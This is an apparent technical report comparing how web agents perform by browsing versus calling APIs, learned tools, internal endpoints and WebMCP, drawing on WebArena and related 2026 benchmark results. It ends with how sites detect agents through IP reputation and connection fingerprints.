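In the WebArena experiments, APIs made the agent more expensive. The results probably differ because these shops offered a few functions for searching and buying, while the hybrid agent on WebArena had to deal with documentation for hundreds of endpoints. Where an API is small and suits the task, losing it may slow the agent down more than it lowers the success rate. GPT-5 averaged 522 seconds per task by browsing and 94 seconds through MCP.

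### Scores of 2026 models on test sites

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models have scored higher on the revised WebArena Verified. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports 67.3% for GPT-5.4 and 65.4% for GPT-5.2.

These are probably browsing scores, because OpenAI describes the interaction as driven by the DOM and screenshots. But in the same announcement, OpenAI praises GPT-5.4's ability to write code that controls a browser, and it does not say whether the model could also use code to call the sites' endpoints. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* states more clearly that agents in its own runs on the benchmark used standard browser actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling.

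*Web$hell* reports a score with better-documented rules. Its agent, which runs on GPT-5.6 Luna, completed 67.9% of the WebArena Verified tasks. An interface converts each page into a structured set of files that list each button or form with its label and the options it accepts. The agent can search these files, read parts of them, and operate the controls on the live page. None of the operations described calls a site's own API.

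The same model scored 57.5% with another tool that lets an agent search and operate a page's accessibility tree from a command line. It scored only 26.4% with a web research system that gives the model cleaned-up text, which often omits the page's controls. The 10-point difference between the two better interfaces is nearly as large as GPT-5's gain from APIs in the hybrid agent.

The way a page is presented to an agent can affect whether it completes a task. In one case, an agent had to find an old article in a news archive, but its view of the page showed the search form as an unlabeled text box and button. It kept pressing "load more" until it ran out of turns. The *Web$hell* agent recognized the search form and used it to find the article.

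The newest scores come from a larger set of sites in *WebArena-Pro*, for which Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) set up 20 web applications, including a file store, a team chat and a flight search, and wrote 300 tasks. The two best agents each completed 62.3%. The researchers discarded tasks that a test agent solved on its first attempt, and 79 of the remaining tasks depend on audio or video, so the scores don't mean that agents have become worse since GPT-5.4.

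The two best agents are coding agents. They had browser controls and a command line, but they couldn't run their own JavaScript in the browser. At least some of the applications have an API, and a command line can send requests to it, so the rules didn't confine these agents to browsing. Kerboua and colleagues counted how often the agents used each tool over the 300 tasks.

| Agent | Model | Success rate | Browser calls | Command-line calls |
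|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 9,206 | 6 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 7,806 | 341 |
| OpenCode | Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 7,873 | 43 |
| OpenCode | Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 55.7% | 7,321 | 428 |
| OpenCode | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 9,198 | 1,126 |

Codex tied for the best score of the five agents while using the command line only six times, so its success can't have depended much on API calls made that way. (This count excludes its thousands of calls to a function that coordinates its other tools.) An agent can therefore reach the top score almost entirely through the browser. The agent that used the command line most had the lowest score, but the agents ran on different models, so this doesn't show that the command line did any harm.

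The scaffold made a large difference here too. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.0% of the tasks in OpenCode but 29.3% in a general-purpose browsing agent built on BrowserGym. Kerboua and colleagues warn that the agents also differed in how many tokens they used and how often they could look at a page, so the 19-point gap isn't purely due to better design.

None of these 2026 runs compares the same agent with and without APIs, so they show what agents can achieve mostly by browsing but not what an API would add. Lou and colleagues found that API access reduced GPT-5's failures by about a fifth in the hybrid agent. As a rough guess, the same reduction would add about seven points to an agent that already completes 67.9% of its tasks. The gain could be smaller if no endpoint covers the remaining tasks, or larger if many of them involve long lists that code can process quickly.

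## What the test sites supply that real sites may withhold

Using GPT-5, the hybrid agent completed about 96 more WebArena tasks with APIs than without them. To call those APIs, it needed endpoints, documentation and credentials, all of which Song and colleagues could provide because they ran their own copies of the sites. On someone else's website, the owner has to provide most of these.

Some real sites do provide what the test sites supply. The API advantage could plausibly carry over to GitLab.com, OpenStreetMap, and the back office of a shop whose owner wants the agent there. It is much less likely to carry over to ordinary online shopping.

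### What the agent received before its first step

The table shows where the hybrid agent's endpoints, documentation and access tokens came from.

| Input | Source on WebArena | Source on a real site |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | The software's developers (988 for GitLab, 556 for Magento, 53 for the map); partly the researchers for the forum's 31 | The site's owner |
| Documentation | Official manuals; GPT-4o for the forum | The site's owner |
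| Access token | The researchers' set-up | The user, if the site issues tokens to ordinary accounts |
| Admin token for the shop's back office | The researchers' set-up | The shop's owner |

The map's 53 endpoints belong to three separate projects. Nominatim looks up places, OSRM plans routes, and OpenStreetMap's own API, which the tasks rarely required, works with the map database. Someone had to work out which projects to combine. The researchers looked up the official documentation by hand for every site except the forum, which had none.

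An endpoint helps only if the agent uses it. In one GitLab task, the agents had to find the email address of the person with the most commits to a project called "ai". The API-only agent got the answer with one request to the endpoint that lists contributors. The hybrid agent tried to count commits by browsing and ran out of steps, despite instructions to try the API first.

GPT-4o could write the forum's manual only because the researchers had the source code, which an outsider wouldn't have for a commercial forum. Even an official manual may not be enough. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (2026), which measures how much of a program's functionality agents can call, cites evidence that agents can plan badly from formally valid documentation.

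The shop's back office needed its own admin token, which allows operations such as changing prices and deleting products. A real owner might hesitate to hand that over. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* warns that an agent with a privileged API key can bypass safeguards such as password prompts and two-factor authentication. A careful owner might instead issue a token that only lets the agent read orders, which would make most of Magento's 556 endpoints useless to it. Song and colleagues report no results with a restricted token.

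### How many tasks the endpoints cover

API coverage is the share of tasks on a site that its endpoints can complete. Song and colleagues estimated it for WebArena by examining 100 randomly chosen tasks that the API-only agent had attempted:

- The agent completed 33 tasks.
- It failed 11 because of mistakes in its API calls, such as badly formatted input.
- It failed 6 because it misunderstood the task.
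- The remaining 50 were impossible to complete through the APIs alone.

Coverage was therefore about 50%, with a margin of error of about ten points. That coverage is low for a benchmark with so many endpoints.

The agent completed 33 of the 50 tasks that the APIs covered, or 66%. An API-only agent's score is its coverage multiplied by its success rate on covered tasks, which here gives 0.50 × 0.66 = 33%. If another site's API covered 25% of tasks and the agent's success rate on them stayed the same, it would complete about 17% of all tasks. A hybrid agent can also complete tasks the API doesn't cover by browsing, but as coverage falls, more of its score depends on how well it browses.

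The forum provides a direct test of what happens when coverage changes. Its software, Postmill, came with 18 endpoints, which lacked common forum functions such as voting on posts. With these endpoints, the API-only agent completed 9.4% of the forum tasks, or 10 out of 106. Song and colleagues then wrote 13 more, including one for voting on posts, to make the API more like the official Reddit site. The agent's score doubled to 18.9%, or 20 tasks. (The paper's appendix describes all 31 endpoints as the researchers' own work, but its account of the experiment says that 18 already existed.)

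The researchers say they wrote the new endpoints without access to WebArena's tasks. With access, they could have built exactly the functions the tasks required. The improvement is only ten tasks, about twice the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

Thirteen endpoints could plausibly have such a large effect. WebArena generates several variants of a task from each template, so one voting endpoint could make a group of tasks possible. Even after the additions, the agent failed 86 of the 106 tasks, and the API still had no way to search for posts.

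Song and colleagues report this comparison only for the API-only agent. The hybrid agent could already vote by clicking, so the new endpoints may have helped it less.

Only the people who run a site can repeat this step, because an endpoint is code on the site's server with access to its data. The researchers could add one because they had Postmill's source code and hosted the forum themselves. A visitor to Reddit can write a script that clicks through its pages, but that is automated browsing, and the script may break when the pages change. Reddit's developers could add endpoints, but site owners may see little reason to. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* points out that adding actions such as sorting a list of products would take developers a lot of work and benefit only agents that call APIs.

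### The test sites and their real counterparts

The GitLab copy is the closest to its real counterpart. It runs GitLab's own software, and the researchers took the documentation from GitLab's public manual. Users of GitLab.com can normally create an access token in their account settings, although some endpoints require a paid plan or administrator rights.

The map's APIs are also publicly documented. The public servers may limit heavy use, but this is unlikely to affect one person's requests, because the tasks that APIs could solve took an average of 2.1 calls across the benchmark. Song and colleagues compare the map tasks to using Google Maps, but being able to call OpenStreetMap's services doesn't give an agent access to Google's.

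The two Magento sites use the same API, but the people using them would have very different access. The owner of a Magento shop can create an admin token and give it to an agent, so the back-office tasks are realistic for owners and their staff. Magento also has endpoints for searching categories, buying products and managing customer accounts, but a shopper's agent can call them only if the shop's owner allows outside programs to do so. The shopper may not know that the shop runs on Magento. Many people also shop on sites that don't use Magento, such as Amazon, which Song and colleagues give as an example of a site with no shopping API.

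Of the test sites, the forum differs most from its real counterpart. Reddit has an official API, but it isn't Postmill's, so an agent that learned to call the test forum's endpoints would have to learn different ones. Reddit's API might cover more tasks than Postmill's 31 endpoints do, so the obstacle is more likely to be permission. Reddit announced charges for heavy users of its API in 2023, and whether a particular agent could use it would depend on Reddit's current prices and approval rules. Other social networks have also tightened access. Twitter eventually locked out third-party clients, Facebook introduced strict reviews of apps that use its API, and Instagram withdrew its public API.

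The table lists these differences alongside how many more tasks GPT-5 completed on each site with APIs, a number calculated from Lou and colleagues' scores.

| Test site | Tasks gained from APIs | Who could use an API on the real counterpart | Transfer of the API gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 24 | Account holders, within the limits of their plan | Plausible |
| Map | 17 | Anyone, on OpenStreetMap | Plausible |
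| Shopping Admin | 20 | The shop's owner and authorized staff | Plausible on Magento shops |
| Shopping | 15 | Shoppers, only if the shop allows it | Unlikely |
| Reddit-like forum | 20 | Developers who meet Reddit's conditions | Uncertain |

The shop front and the forum account for about 35 of the 96 extra tasks. If those two sites had no API and nothing else changed, GPT-5's average gain would fall from 13.4 points to about 8. The gain would be even smaller for a user who shops online more often than they manage code.

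The way WebArena was built probably favors sites with good APIs, because Zhou and colleagues needed software they could download and host themselves. Organizations that install such software often want to connect it to their other systems, so its developers have a reason to provide an API and document it. A company that runs a single website for its own customers has less reason to do this.

### How many websites publish a usable API

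There is no sound estimate of how many websites have a usable API. The best available measurement, from *An Analysis of Public REST Web Service APIs* (2018), covers popular sites and dates from 2017. Neumann, Laranjeiro and Bernardino started with the 4,000 most popular sites, as ranked by the service Alexa, and removed regional duplicates, such as Google's Portuguese site, which left 3,685. They looked on each site for information aimed at developers, and searched Google for the site's name plus "API" if they found nothing or if the site wasn't in English. They counted only APIs that the site's owner had announced.

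They found some kind of API on 681 sites, or 18%. They then analyzed one API from each of 500 sites with APIs described as REST, a common style of web API that GitLab also uses. The table gives their results as shares of the full sample.

| What the site offered | Sites | Share of 3,685 |
|---|---|---|
| Some kind of API | 681 | 18% |
| An API with openly readable documentation in English | 522 | 14% |
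| A REST API, among those examined, that could change data as well as read it | 331 | 9% |
| A REST API, among those examined, with more than 200 operations | 26 | 0.7% |

The second row is slightly too strict here because it excludes sites with documentation in other languages, which language models can read. Including those sites would raise the figure to about 17%.

The 9% is more relevant to a web agent than the 18%, since many tasks involve posting, buying or editing something. As the bottom row shows, three of WebArena's five main sites have APIs with more than 500 endpoints, which is unusual. More than half of the 500 APIs that Neumann and colleagues examined had 20 operations or fewer. A small API can still be useful if it covers the right tasks, as the map's 53 endpoints do.

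Developers also had to register for 82% of the 500 APIs, and 86% required authentication for at least some calls. At least 44% limited the number of calls. Price was rarely an obstacle, because 76% were free and only 4% required a paid plan.

These figures can't be applied directly to web agents today. They are nine years old, and APIs may since have become more common or harder to access. Popular sites can afford to build APIs for outside developers, so the share among all websites is probably lower than 18%. One person did the analysis and may have missed some APIs. The share also varies by industry. Nearly a third of the shopping sites had an API, but a smaller share of gaming sites did.

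Neumann and colleagues recorded whether a site had an API, not whether a visitor could use it to complete a task. eBay, for example, has separate APIs for selling, buying and accounting, and a shopper would need the one for buying. The share of sites with an API usable for a typical visitor's task must be lower than the share with any API, but nobody has measured how much lower.

The most recent large scan, by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, used a narrower measure. It checked sites for files that help agents, including API catalogs, which sit at a standard address and list a site's APIs with links to their documentation, and MCP Server Cards, which describe the functions a site offers to agents through MCP. According to Cloudflare's *AI Insights* page, the scan started with the 200,000 most visited domains and left out categories such as search engines and unreachable sites.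 In April 2026, Jesus and Morrison reported in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* that the two types of file together appeared on fewer than 15 sites.

The scan shows that an agent arriving at an unfamiliar site could almost never find an API automatically through a catalog in this new format. Fifteen or more of the sites may still have had APIs, since a site can have a large, well-documented API without publishing such a catalog.

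The count has also risen quickly. Cloudflare (2026) updates its data weekly, and LLMBase's *Agent Standards* has a copy dated October 12, 2026, which lists 672 sites with API catalogs and 554 with MCP Server Cards. LLMBase doesn't give the number of sites scanned, but it lists 90,723 with a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may fetch. In April, 78% of sites had one. If that share hasn't changed, the scan covers about 116,000 sites, and roughly 0.6% of them have an API catalog.

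Other sources don't fill the gap. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* asserts that most websites lack public APIs, which is consistent with the 2017 figures, but it gives no measurement. Its lead author also works for the company that makes the tool it presents. The paper mentions that the marketplace RapidAPI lists more than 40,000 official APIs, but that number can't be converted into a share of websites because it doesn't include sites without an API. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* examines 30 software systems, all selected from those with public API documentation.

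## What an agent can use when a site publishes no API

An agent on a site with no published API can use learned tools, call the internal endpoints behind the pages, or use functions that the site offers specifically to agents. With these options, it doesn't have to click through every page one step at a time.

So far, none of these alternatives fully replaces a good official API. Learned tools mostly help weaker models. Internal endpoints can make reading data much faster, but it is often unclear whether an agent may call them. Functions built for agents avoid that problem, but they exist only where a site or its hosting platform provides them, and the main standard for them is still a draft.

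### How SkillWeaver learns tools

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) has a model explore each site before it receives any user's task. The model looks at a page and proposes a short, reusable skill that it doesn't have yet. An agent tries the skill, and a language model judges from the actions and screenshots whether it worked. If it did, a model turns the steps into a Python function that operates the browser through Playwright, a browser automation library. The system then runs the function with test inputs and corrects it if it fails.

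Zheng and colleagues ran 160 rounds on each site. Each round was either an attempt at a new skill or a test of an existing one. Later functions can call earlier ones. For example, one function closes a pop-up and then applies several search filters.

An agent can identify a pill on Drugs.com with one call to a function that takes the text printed on the pill and, optionally, its color and shape. The function opens the site's pill identifier, accepts the terms, fills in the form and clicks "Search". At first it had trouble with the last step because several elements on the page matched its description of the search button, so the model wrote a more specific description.

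These functions, which Zheng and colleagues call "APIs", only automate the GUI. They need no endpoint on the site's server, and they may break if the site changes its pages.

On WebArena, the learned functions raised GPT-4o's score from 22.6% to 29.8% and GPT-4o-mini's from 9.2% to 14.1%. Zheng and colleagues also compared the functions with official APIs. The functions did about as well on the forum and the shop, where the official APIs are mediocre, but worse on GitLab and the map, where the APIs are good.

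The researchers also tested four real websites, where the score rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, which works out to 32 of 57 tasks completed instead of 23. Five of the nine extra tasks were on the drug site, three on a flight site, one on a recipe site and none on a car site. This is encouraging, but the gain is less than twice its standard error. The researchers used only sites that had at least eight tasks in a larger benchmark and that Playwright could access, which left out any site that blocked it.

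An agent can still fail with a working function if it enters the wrong input. When asked for gluten-free chocolate chip cookies without nuts, GPT-4o picked a suitable search function but entered "chocolate chip, -nuts" as the ingredients, and the site returned no results.

Exploring a real site also has risks that don't exist on WebArena, which researchers can reset afterwards. A model that practices posting comments or placing orders on a live site may post real comments and place real orders. Zheng and colleagues told their agent to avoid actions such as creating accounts or contacting people, and they checked its actions by hand during the live tests. These precautions are sensible but make it hard to learn tools for tasks that change something on a site.

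### How WALT learns tools

*WALT* (Prabhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) is designed to produce fewer and more general tools. It looks for functions that the site's designers already built, such as searching, sorting and commenting, instead of saving whatever an agent happened to do. On WebArena, it has an average of 8 tools per site, compared with 88 for SkillWeaver.

A browsing agent first visits the main sections of a site, opens menus and lists the functions that seem useful. It then demonstrates each function while the system records which page elements it uses. A second agent turns the recording into a script and defines its inputs. Another browsing agent tests the script, and the second agent corrects any errors. Only scripts that pass within a fixed number of attempts become available as tools for real tasks.

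The second agent also looks for clicks it can replace by changing the page's URL. One of WALT's tools sorts search results by date or price. A person would use a menu for this, but the site stores the sorting choice in the URL, so the tool changes two values there and loads the new page. Searching a classifieds site for the cheapest blue kayak can take more than eight steps in the browser, while a WALT tool can search for the words, select the "Boats" category and sort by price in one call.

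WALT has some protection against page changes. Its scripts store several ways of finding each element, and if a script fails, a new agent tries to finish the job by browsing. Prabhu and colleagues still expect trouble from major redesigns, CAPTCHAs, and sites that show different versions of a page to different visitors.

An agent with learned tools scored 50.1% on WebArena and 52.9% on VisualWebArena, but it also had a better page reader and a separate check of whether it had finished the task. On VisualWebArena's classifieds site, the agent using GPT-5-mini completed 57.5% of the 234 tasks with none of these three features, 61.5% with learned tools alone, and 64.1% with all three. Learned tools alone therefore added about nine completed tasks.

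When the researchers demonstrated the functions themselves, the resulting tools raised the score to 66.0%. They say WALT recovers most of this performance on its own, but the 64.1% they use for comparison also includes the other improvements. With tools alone, WALT's own exploration gave about half the gain from human demonstrations.

### Which models benefit from learned tools

Zheng and colleagues found larger relative gains for the weaker model, while Prabhu and colleagues say stronger models benefit more. The evidence for the second claim is weak. On the classifieds site, tools added 1.5 points for GPT-4.1, 2.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.0 for GPT-5-mini. The largest and smallest gains differ by only about six tasks.

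Lou and colleagues tested both sets of tools with the same five models they used for the hybrid agent. The table gives average scores on the five WebArena sites.

| Model | WALT without tools | WALT with tools | SkillWeaver without tools | SkillWeaver with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.9 | 50.9 | 39.2 | 37.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.2 | 46.0 | 26.0 | 27.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 44.5 | 46.6 | 32.8 | 30.4 |
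| Mistral Large 3.1 | 35.3 | 40.2 | 23.6 | 22.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | 24.4 | 28.6 | 11.0 | 13.1 |

Lou and colleagues conclude that learned tools reliably help only models clearly weaker than the one that wrote them. GPT-5-mini, the default in WALT's code, probably wrote WALT's tools. The three models that scored below GPT-5-mini without tools all improved with them, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 didn't. GPT-4o wrote most of SkillWeaver's tools, and of the models tested, only GPT-5-nano is clearly weaker than GPT-4o.

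GPT-5's losses of about two points are small enough to be chance, so it is safer to say that the tools didn't help it than that they did harm. By contrast, official APIs added 13 points for GPT-5 in the hybrid agent.

These results also suggest that most of WALT's original success came from the model and the rest of the scaffold rather than the learned tools. With GPT-5 and no learned tools, the agent scored 52.9% on WebArena and 52.8% on VisualWebArena, about the same as Prabhu and colleagues reported with tools. The set-ups differed, though, because Prabhu and colleagues used GPT-5 only for planning and GPT-5-mini for operating the browser.

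Lou and colleagues had different models write the tools to see whether better ones would help GPT-5. They did this on one site per system because generating tools is expensive.

| System and site | Model using the tools | No tools | Tools by GPT-4o | Tools by GPT-5-mini | Tools by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillWeaver, back office | GPT-5 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| SkillWeaver, back office | GPT-5-mini | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.7 | 31.3 |
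| SkillWeaver, back office | GPT-5-nano | 9.9 | 12.1 | 16.5 | 17.6 |
| WALT, forum | GPT-5 | 47.4 | 37.7 | 39.5 | 48.2 |
| WALT, forum | GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 31.6 | 33.3 | 43.0 |
| WALT, forum | GPT-5-nano | 17.5 | 24.6 | 27.2 | 29.8 |

GPT-5 improved only when it used tools it had written itself, and then it completed just one or two more tasks per site. On the forum, its score fell by almost ten points when it used tools written by GPT-4o. GPT-5-nano improved with every set of tools, and it improved most with the set GPT-5 wrote.

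The pattern has exceptions. GPT-5-mini gained a few points in the back office from its own tools and even from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's original seven-point gain in SkillWeaver also came from tools based on its own exploration. One possible reason is that another model, o3-mini, helped write those tools. Zheng and colleagues also set a ten-step limit, which makes a function that replaces several clicks more valuable.

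Learned tools therefore make sense when a developer wants to run a cheap model many times on the same site, because a strong model can explore the site once and build tools for the cheap model to use. But on the forum, GPT-5-nano with GPT-5's tools completed 29.8% of the tasks, while GPT-5 completed 47.4% by browsing alone. A user who cares mainly about success would do better to pay for the stronger model.

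Plain-language instructions may be a better way than functions to give a strong model what a weaker one has learned. Lou and colleagues rewrote SkillWeaver's functions as such instructions. To process an order in the shop's back office, for example, the agent is told to open the order list, find the order, create an invoice and then create a shipment. GPT-5 did better with the instructions than with the original functions or no help. Lou and colleagues think this is because the model could follow the useful parts of the instructions and ignore the rest, which it can't do once a function is running. GPT-5-nano, however, did better with the functions.

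### How often agents use learned tools

Lou and colleagues also counted how many different tools each system used per task. For the hybrid agent, "tools" means official API endpoints.

| System | Tasks where it used no tool | Success with no tool | Success with one tool | Success with two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WALT | 45% | 56.3% | 43.6% | 32.1% |
| SkillWeaver | 21% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 27.5% |
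| Hybrid agent | 11% | 39.0% | 50.3% | 41.2% |

WALT didn't use its tools on nearly half the tasks, and Lou and colleagues take this as a sign that the tools cover too little of what users want. The hybrid agent called an API on all but 11% of tasks. Part of this difference must come from the hybrid agent's prompt, which told it to try the API first, so the 11% doesn't reliably measure how much the APIs cover.

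Both systems with learned tools did worst on tasks where they combined several tools. Harder tasks may need more tools, so this doesn't prove that the tools caused the failures. But there is some evidence that the tools are a problem. Many of SkillWeaver's functions try to do a whole task at once, such as finding a product and marking it as on sale, and the agent never used a large share of them on WebArena. When it tried an overly specific function, it sometimes had to recover from errors or keep adjusting the inputs.

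Learned tools also don't always save work. They reduced the number of steps in WALT but left it roughly unchanged in SkillWeaver, and they generally increased token use in both. Exploring the site beforehand takes additional work.

### Calling a site's internal endpoints

An agent that calls a site's internal endpoints directly can skip loading and reading the pages that normally use them. In principle, these endpoints could cover many of the pages' functions, which official APIs rarely do.

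*Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) presents Unbrowse, the best-documented attempt to use the internal APIs that a site's own pages call. Unbrowse observes the requests that pages make during ordinary browsing and stores descriptions of them in an index that many agents share. When an agent later needs the same kind of information, Unbrowse looks for a matching description and sends the request without opening a browser. If it finds none, it opens the site in a browser and adds what it learns to the index. Login details stay on the user's machine.

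In a test on 20 websites that weren't yet in the index, Unbrowse produced descriptions for 18 and couldn't identify an endpoint on the other two. This suggests that internal endpoints are common, although with only 20 sites the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A description also doesn't guarantee that an agent can do whatever a user asks on that site. Before adding a description to the index, Unbrowse checks that it is properly structured but doesn't send a live request to see if the endpoint works.

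The first visit took a mean of 12.4 seconds because the system had to open the site and analyze it. The researchers estimate that a user needs to repeat a popular request three to five times before the time saved makes up for the slow first visit.

In the main result, Unbrowse took an average of 950 milliseconds to fetch information across 94 websites, compared with 3,404 milliseconds for a browser. That speed helps an agent that makes many requests, but for several reasons it is weak evidence of how many tasks an agent could complete.

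All 94 sites were already in the index, so the researchers had excluded any site where Unbrowse had found nothing. Both methods had two practice runs before the measured one. The researchers kept only tasks on which the browser and Unbrowse returned equivalent information, so the test couldn't measure how often either fails.

The tasks all involved looking something up, such as the number of stars on a GitHub repository or the top five stories on Hacker News, so the test didn't cover buying, posting or changing anything. GitHub and Hacker News have official APIs, so the test wasn't limited to sites that lack one.

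The browser in this comparison ran a prepared script that loaded the page and copied out the right fields, with no language model deciding what to click. A web agent would have been much slower, so Unbrowse might save more time in practice than the test shows, if it has the right endpoint.

Most of the sites also did little to block automated requests. Of the 94, 61 had no significant bot detection, 24 had basic rate limits, and 9 had stronger protection. The median speedup was 2.1 times on the heavily protected sites, compared with 6.8 times on unprotected ones. The researchers excluded sites that block all traffic from outside a browser, where they say direct requests would fail entirely.

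The lead author's company runs Unbrowse and charges for searches of the index, so an independent test would be valuable. The researchers published their data, which should make such a test easier.

### Whether an agent may use internal endpoints

An endpoint may respond to an agent that doesn't have permission to use it. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* says sites that haven't agreed to take part are in a "grey area". It cites *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 US appeals court decision, to support the view that collecting publicly available data doesn't necessarily violate the main US anti-hacking law, but adds that later rulings have complicated the question. Public data is also the easier case, and many tasks that people want agents to do, such as changing an order, happen inside an account and are subject to the site's terms of use.

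At the time of the paper, Unbrowse didn't check a site's robots.txt file, though its developers planned to add this check. They also propose letting site owners register and charge a small fee for each request. An owner who registered would have given permission, but the endpoint would then be closer to an official API than to an internal one.

Site owners have practical reasons to object to agents calling their internal endpoints. According to *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, developers design these endpoints to communicate only with browsers. An agent that calls them directly may cause side effects that the normal page would have prevented. Site owners can also change an endpoint at any time because they have made no commitment to outside users. For this reason, Unbrowse tests its stored read endpoints every six hours.

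An agent that depends on internal endpoints might score well on WebArena, where the researchers own the sites, but have no legitimate way to use the same method on a commercial site.

### Interfaces that sites build for agents

A site owner can avoid the permission problem by offering functions to agents directly. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* argued in 2025 that agents should have their own interface, an "Agentic Web Interface", because pages are built for people and APIs for developers. It would show an agent only the information it needs, and the owner could let the agent do more than a typical API allows but less than a human visitor can.

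One of the paper's main arguments is about cost. The full HTML of a page can exceed a million tokens, so reading it at each step of a 20-step task could cost about $40 with GPT-4.1. This is an extreme case because most agents read a shortened version, but even those use much of their budget on page text. The paper also argues that site owners would benefit, because they could queue agents and keep the site fast for people. It calls for a common standard that is safe, cheap to host and easy for developers to adopt, but deliberately offers no prototype.

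WebMCP, a proposed browser standard, lets a site offer functions that an agent can call through the page. The site's developers write JavaScript functions for useful actions or add labels to existing HTML forms. When an agent opens the page, the browser gives it a list of the available functions, what each does and what inputs it needs. The agent picks a function and supplies the inputs, and the page runs it and returns structured data. *WebMCP updates, clarifications, and next steps* (Brosset, 2026) explains that the browser handles the communication with the agent, so the site's developers don't have to implement MCP.

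WebMCP removes much of the preparation the hybrid agent needed on WebArena. The page supplies the documentation, so nobody has to collect it in advance. The functions also run in the page the user has open, so an agent can often use the user's existing login instead of a separate access token. But the agent still has to reach the page, and it needs a browser that supports WebMCP.

### How many sites use WebMCP

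Real use of WebMCP is recent. PPC Land's *Chrome 149 origin trial puts WebMCP in developers' hands at last* (2026) describes the trial Google announced in May as the first chance to test WebMCP on production traffic. An origin trial lets participating sites turn on an experimental browser feature for their real visitors. Web Platform DX's entry *navigator.modelContext*, which predates the trial, put usage at about 0.000% of page loads.

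WebMCP adoption picked up in August. According to Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, Shopify added ten WebMCP functions to every store that uses Liquid, its template system. Cloudflare released a preview that can add WebMCP to a site without changing the site's own code. OpenAI then let eligible users' agents call WebMCP functions in ChatGPT's desktop browser. An agent there can search a Shopify store's catalog, fill a cart and take the user to the checkout, but the checkout function doesn't complete the purchase.

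Shopify's decision shows how adoption could grow quickly. The company added the functions to all of these stores at once, so shop owners didn't have to do anything. Many of them would probably never have built an API for shoppers' agents.

Still, Search Engine Journal cautions that this isn't widespread adoption yet, and there seems to be no published count of sites with WebMCP functions. Nabors (2026) notes in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that WebMCP is a draft by a community group at the web standards body W3C and isn't on the track to become an official standard. The group removed one of WebMCP's main functions in March, only weeks after Brosset used that function to explain how WebMCP works. Microsoft helped write the draft, but users of its Edge browser must turn WebMCP on in a hidden setting. In October, Chrome for Developers (2026) still described it as subject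 to change.

Not every site owner will want to support WebMCP. The Decoder's *Google's WebMCP moves the web closer to becoming a structured database* describes a dilemma for sites if agents take over tasks such as product searches and price comparisons. A site that earns money from advertising, for example, has little reason to help agents complete these tasks without a person looking at the page. The article also notes that WebMCP leaves protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, to the agents themselves.

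### Whether API-rich tests will become more realistic

Shopify's stores already offer functions that agents can call for shopping that previously required browsing, and other large platforms could do the same. If such functions spread, a benchmark on which every site offers them will look more like the real web, which is a reasonable argument for continuing to test hybrid agents on sites with APIs.

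WebArena's APIs are a poor model of new interfaces such as WebMCP. WebArena's shop has 556 endpoints, while a Shopify store has ten WebMCP functions for shoppers. These functions help with finding products and filling a cart, but they wouldn't cover a WebArena task such as changing the delivery address of the latest order.

Sites will probably continue to offer functions for only some tasks. In *Intent to Experiment*, the plan for the Chrome trial, the developers expect site owners to build functions for the tasks most valuable to them. A shop would likely start with buying, and might never add a function for cancelling a subscription or finding every negative review. An agent would have to do those tasks by browsing.

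The four simulated shops that Steiner and colleagues built are a closer match to WebMCP, because their MCP agent also had a small set of functions for searching and buying. With GPT-5, that agent was much faster than the browsing agent but only slightly more successful. If WebMCP has a similar effect, it will mainly make strong models faster, and a 13-point gain from hundreds of official endpoints would overstate how much it improves their success rate.

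## How bot defenses and login walls change the task

On WebArena, an agent starts every task already signed in to the site. On a real site, it may first have to get past a bot defense, which detects automated visitors and blocks or challenges them, and then a login wall, which restricts the pages behind it to signed-in visitors. Either can stop the agent before it starts the task.

Bot defenses probably block a hybrid agent's code more often than its browser. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) found that simple scripts failed three common defenses that most of the web agents tested passed.

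### One request on a defended site

Suppose a user wants to change the delivery address of an order at a shop with no usable API. A browsing agent would open the order page, fill in the form and click "Save". A hybrid agent could do the same or try to send the change directly to the shop's server from a Python script. The shop can check either request at several points, although few sites use every check and the order varies.

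The shop can first check the IP address a request comes from. Commercial services keep lists of addresses that belong to data centers or have a record of abuse. A click and a script look the same in this check if both come from the user's own computer. If the browser runs on the user's laptop but the script runs in the agent provider's cloud, only the script comes from a data center. Fayolle and colleagues found that a reputation service listed 88% of the addresses used by ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, as hosting or data-center addresses, and none of those used by agents on the researchers' own machines.

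The next clue is the software that makes the connection. To open an encrypted connection, a program first sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. This list differs between programs and can serve as a fingerprint, so a site can often tell Chrome from a Python library before sending any page. A hybrid agent that uses both can therefore look like two visitors, only one of which resembles a person. OpenClaw, an open-source agent in the same study, used both. Its Chrome connections had fingerprints that also appeared when a person used Chrome, while its Python requests had a fingerprint that otherwise appeared only with cURL, a command-line download tool.

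Once a page has loaded, its JavaScript can collect a browser fingerprint made up of details such as the screen size, fonts and number of processor cores. An agent's browser returns these values, though some may look unusual. A plain Python request doesn't run the JavaScript, so it returns none of them.

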